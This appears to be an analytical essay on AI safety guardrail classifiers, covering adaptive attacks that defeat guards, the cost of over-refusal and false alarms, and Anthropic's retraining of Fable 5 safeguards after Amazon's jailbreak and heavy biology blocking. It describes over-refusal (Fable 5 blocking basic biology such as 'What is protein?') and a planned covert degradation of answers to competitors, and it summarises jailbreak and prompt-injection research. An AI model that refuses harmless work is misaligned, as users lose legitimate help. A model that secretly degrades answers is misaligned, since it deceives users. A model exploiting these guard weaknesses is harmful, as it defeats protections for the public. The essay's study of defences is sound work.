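A guard that blocks new families of attack may still fail against someone who studies it. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained a guard that let through 1.0–1.8% of attacks from known families and 1.2–2.0% from held-out ones, compared with 85–88% before training. An automated search that could see the guard's score still beat it on 47 of 50 requests.

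The success rate on a held-out family is an average over a fixed sample of attacks, but an attacker looks for the exceptions that get through. Repeated attempts alone can find one, and feedback, such as a score or a refusal, lets the attacker focus on whatever comes closest to working.

Published defences have done badly against this kind of attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including three trained on examples of attacks. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacker in Diao and colleagues' experiment also finished ahead of its target.

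Google DeepMind designed its testing of Gemini with adaptive attackers in mind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how the company protects the model from prompt injection. They warn that the obvious method, training each new version on attacks that worked against earlier ones, may still leave the model vulnerable to new attacks in the same situation, because people can write only a limited range of examples.

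DeepMind's researchers built automated attackers for different purposes. One adapts earlier successful attacks to new situations and can produce many thousands of examples. DeepMind used it mainly to create training data for Gemini 2.5. The others develop attacks through repeated attempts on the version under test, so the attacks change when the defences do. The researchers found that many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed against slightly adjusted versions of the same attacks.

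The automated attackers develop each attack on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers measure its success on a separate set. This held-out set tests how widely an attack works, not how widely the fix works, so a developer reading "held-out" results needs to check which one they measure. An attack's reach matters because an attacker who can use one message on many people is much more dangerous than one who has to write a new message for each target. Against Gemini 2.0 with no added defences, at least one automated attacker found an attack that succeeded in over 70% of the test conversations, whatever the private information or tool involved.

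Shi and colleagues conclude that training on attacks makes a model more resistant to known attacks. They don't claim that the model is robust, because nobody can list all the possible attacks. They recommend further protection in the software around the model, which can limit the damage when the model fails.

### What it is worth to raise the attacker's cost

A fix can be useful without stopping every attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that guardrail classifiers have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Shi and colleagues argue that most defences for AI systems work by making an attack harder and more expensive, even if still possible. On this view, Redwood's classifier partly succeeded because it doubled the time contractors needed to find a successful attack.

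However, the extra effort needed to get past a guard can depend heavily on the attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two automated attack methods against the same guard, with 300 attempts each. The first method succeeded 3% of the time and the second 19.3%. The guard still stopped about four in five of the second method's attempts, but that method tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per harmful request, compared with 720 for the first. A developer who had tested only the first method would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to get past the guard.

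Attackers can also share what they find. Redwood's training added 13 minutes to the search for a successful attack with the tool. If a thousand people then used that attack once each, the added cost would be less than a second per use. The cost of each harmful reply is roughly

c / u,

where c is the cost of finding an attack and u is the number of times people can use it before the developer blocks it. Doubling c doubles the cost of each reply. If the developer also detected the attack sooner and reduced u from 1,000 to 10, the cost of each reply would be 200 times as high as before. A fix with limited reach is therefore worth much more to a developer who notices new attacks quickly. It is worth less when a single success does serious harm, because then u hardly matters.

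An experiment could measure both quantities. The developer would randomly assign red-teamers to the repaired or the unrepaired system without telling them which they had, and offer the same reward for success on each. Redwood used a similar design when it assigned contractors a classifier each day without revealing which version it was. The developer would record the time and number of attempts before each person's first success. The results would have to include people who gave up, since excluding them would hide the cases where the fix worked best. Other participants would then try each successful attack on different requests, to see how widely it could spread. The experiment needs several groups with different skills and tools, because a fix that delays beginners for a week may delay an expert for ten minutes.

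Even a good experiment wouldn't show what real attackers do when a method stops working. For a minor failure, the developer could release the fix to some randomly chosen accounts a few weeks before the rest and compare the number of harmful replies in the two groups. A separate grader, or people, would have to count them, because the repaired classifier can't reliably detect its own misses. If harmful replies fell and stayed down, the extra effort discouraged attackers. If they soon returned to the old level through a different attack family, the fix only changed the method attackers used.

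## What fixes cost in refused harmless requests

Gupta and colleagues found that models trained on attacks alone refused most harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Nothing in the training discouraged this, because if every example ends in a refusal, a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly.

Adding ordinary harmless prompts removes that solution but leaves an easier one than understanding the request. Suppose a developer trains a guardrail classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and the word "inject" appears in 30% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts. By Bayes' rule, the word multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by

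0.30 / 0.005 = 60.

A classifier that relies on this pattern will probably flag a nurse who asks how to inject insulin. If the developer adds harmless prompts about insulin, vaccines and database code until "inject" appears in 30% of the harmless examples too, the ratio falls to 1 and the word no longer helps the classifier tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It then has to use something else, such as what the user wants to do.

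Topics and formats cause the same problem. Sangfor's classifier flagged most harmless role-play prompts until the company retrained it on both harmful and harmless examples in that format. But developers can only balance the training examples for patterns they know about, so they need tests that reveal the others.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, *XSTest*. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("How do I kill a Python process?"), figures of speech, and questions about historical events. Another 200 prompts resemble these but are harmful, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright, which the researchers blamed on the model relying too much on particular words.

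*InjecGuard* (2024) applied the idea to classifiers that detect prompt injection. Its test set, NotInject, contains 339 harmless prompts, each with one to three words that are common in injection attacks. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell to around 60% on this set, where a classifier that labeled every prompt harmless would have scored 100%.

The InjecGuard researchers also searched for trigger words without guessing, by running the entries in the classifier's vocabulary through the trained classifier one at a time and noting which ones it flagged. A language model then wrote harmless prompts containing those words, and the researchers retrained the classifier with them. Like the method in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, this one looks for words and phrases, so it is less likely to detect when a classifier wrongly flags a whole subject or style of conversation.

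These test sets are useful for finding a bias but too small to measure a low error rate. A system that answered all 250 harmless XSTest prompts could still refuse up to 1.2% of similar prompts, at 95% confidence. That rate would be far too high for a large service.

### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

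| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags (1.9%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of the same guardrail's flags would be correct, so the developer might not expect any trouble. At the 0.1% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues used to set one of their thresholds, the service would wrongly flag 10,000 requests a day.

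Now suppose the developer retrains the guardrail on a failure. Detection rises to 97%, and the false positive rate rises to 0.06%. The guardrail catches two more harmful requests a day and flags 1,000 more harmless ones, or 500 for each extra catch. Few developers would notice the higher false positive rate in a test. They would need about 860,000 harmless prompts for each version of the guardrail, with different prompts for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

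The average rate also doesn't show whether false flags are concentrated in one subject. If biology questions made up 1% of the traffic and received all 5,000 false flags, 5% of harmless biology questions would trigger the guardrail.

How much a flag affects the user depends on what it triggers. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess many conversations for possible harm just after it replies. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Claude Fable 5, this catches 94% of the high-priority conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a false positive rate of 1%. If each request in the example were a separate conversation, that rate would produce about 100,000 false flags a day, too many for a filter that blocks replies. But these flags only mark conversations for later review, so the user can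 keep working, though Anthropic may keep the conversation for investigation.

### Retraining on Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

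A rate per session isn't directly comparable to a rate per request. If 0.05% of harmless requests are falsely flagged and the errors are independent, about 5% of sessions containing 100 harmless requests would have at least one false flag. The launch figure also includes blocks that Anthropic intended.

Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day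 with a classifier trained to block the behaviour described in the report.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gives no figure for the increase. In a list published in July, Anthropic included debugging and secure coding among the uses its cyber classifiers are not meant to block, so these extra flags are mistakes under its own policy. They probably occur because a programmer fixing a bug and an attacker looking for a weakness may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code.

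The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic does not say whether the test used new requests or different wording, and it gives no before-and-after rates for other techniques. It says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it was describing the model's safeguards in general, not reporting a test of the new classifier. SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute got past the launch safeguards on some cyber requests within hours, though it did not complete any long attack task. Rerunning those attacks on the July classifier would help show whether the fix works against other techniques.

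CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI systems, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the phrase to CAISI, but it comes from Anthropic's post, which includes none of CAISI's results. The praise also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon had got past, so it isn't evidence that retraining improved them.

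The two sides disagree about how serious the failure was. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as a precaution. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

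If Anthropic is right, blocking the technique prevented little harm directly, because an attacker could have used another model. The new classifier's main benefit was then probably helping to bring Fable 5 back. If the Fox Business account is right, the fix was much more valuable, and so was testing whether it stopped related attacks.

### Retraining because of false alarms

Anthropic's next major update to the classifiers, in August, responded to the opposite problem of blocking too much. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It wanted to release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier.

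The first version blocked some very basic questions. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" in launch week, a less capable model answered instead (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). seconds0 ran a small test of Fable 5 using 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
| --- | --- |
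| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| The other three subjects | 17 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. seconds0 calls the overall figure of 36% a false positive rate, but it depends on how many biology questions the sample contained, and it includes subjects that Anthropic had chosen to block. The results for individual subjects are more informative. Virology, where caution is more justified, had fewer blocks than high-school biology, so the classifier seems to have reacted to the subject much more than to the danger. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but a sample that small can't rule out a block rate of 6%.

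Anthropic fixed this by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. Users should now get answers about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, Opus 5.

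Some fallbacks are correct, so a fall in fallbacks doesn't show how far false alarms fell. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 100 of them on requests the policy is meant to block. If retraining the classifier cut fallbacks by 85%, 150 would remain, but these could be different mixes of correct fallbacks and false alarms.

| | Correct blocks | False alarms | Total fallbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
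| Before | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| After, with detection unchanged | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| After, with everything blocked less often | 15 | 135 | 150 |

In the second row, the classifier has become much more precise. In the third, it lets through 85 requests a day that it used to stop, which a developer could achieve just by raising the threshold. Telling these apart requires the detection rate for harmful requests before and after the change. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the body of the post doesn't include a rate. The rewritten rules make the second row's outcome more plausible than the third's, but they don't show how close the classifier came to it.

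Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the result as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure instead covered all biology fallbacks. The two figures could be nearly the same if most of the original fallbacks were elementary questions, which is likely for a classifier that blocked almost everything.

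### Fewer blocks through a change of policy

The September release also reduced cyber blocks. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A block on vulnerability finding that counted as correct in August would count as a false alarm in September, even if the classifier gave the request the same score. Most of the behaviour in Amazon's report was vulnerability finding, so a developer who had stored those cases as "block" in June would have needed to review them within three months.

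Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test how the Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards handle harmful requests, and another firm, Gray Swan, ran automated tests. The company says it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is broader evidence than the July result, which covered a single technique, but it doesn't rule out that the classifier became worse at stopping less severe attacks.

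The next version, Fable 5.2, reduced blocks again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Combined with the September reduction, the cybersecurity fall would leave about 16% of the earlier cyber blocks, although the two figures cover different products. The company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders could judge that claim if the company published each version's attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks alongside its number of blocks.

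### How many false alarms are worth accepting

Anthropic defends its early caution by arguing that without a broad biology classifier, it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology. It also argues that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the safety margin, as it believes happened in the Amazon case.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on the harm on each side. Let H be the harm from answering a harmful request and C the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one. In the base-rate example, the guardrail does more good than harm if

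95 × H > 5,000 × C,

so a harmful reply has to be at least 53 times as bad as a false flag. Serious help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition. The retraining in the same example is harder to justify, because each extra catch costs 500 false flags. A developer who judges a fix by the average performance of the whole guardrail could therefore approve a change that costs more than it is worth.

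Falling back to another model makes C smaller than a plain refusal would. The change of model may hardly matter to someone with a simple question, but it matters more to someone who is paying for the stronger model or is halfway through a long task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users had sessions stop partway through after harmless requests triggered the safeguards.

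The blocks also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, but still achieved the highest score recorded up to then. On other tests, it ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but much lower when evaluators counted refusals as failures. Researchers would want to count refusals if they were measuring the system that customers use, but not if they were measuring the underlying model's knowledge.

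Some of the strongest objections at launch concerned a different safeguard. Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5's answers worse when someone seemed to be using it to develop competing language models. Understanding AI quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling the plan "appalling" and former White House AI policy adviser Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile". They objected more to the secrecy and the restriction on research than to the classifier's mistakes.

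Making a safeguard visible may increase false positives. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives, according to the company. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Users, the only people able to report the remaining mistakes, can now see when the safeguard has affected them, but they may be interrupted more often.

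People concerned with national security are pushing for stricter safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily get past the safeguards, the model could pose risks serious enough to prompt government intervention. The June suspension gave developers a practical reason to agree. Every user lost access to the model for 19 days because of a failure that Anthropic considered minor, which is a much larger loss than some extra flags during debugging.

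Security professionals and life scientists can apply through Anthropic's access programmes to use Mythos with fewer restrictions in their own fields. This reduces false alarms for the people who would otherwise get the most of them. It also makes a flag on the remaining public traffic more likely to be correct, because that traffic no longer includes many legitimate specialists. The programmes do little for students, hobbyists or small companies that can't get approval, whose harmless requests still have to pass the public classifier.
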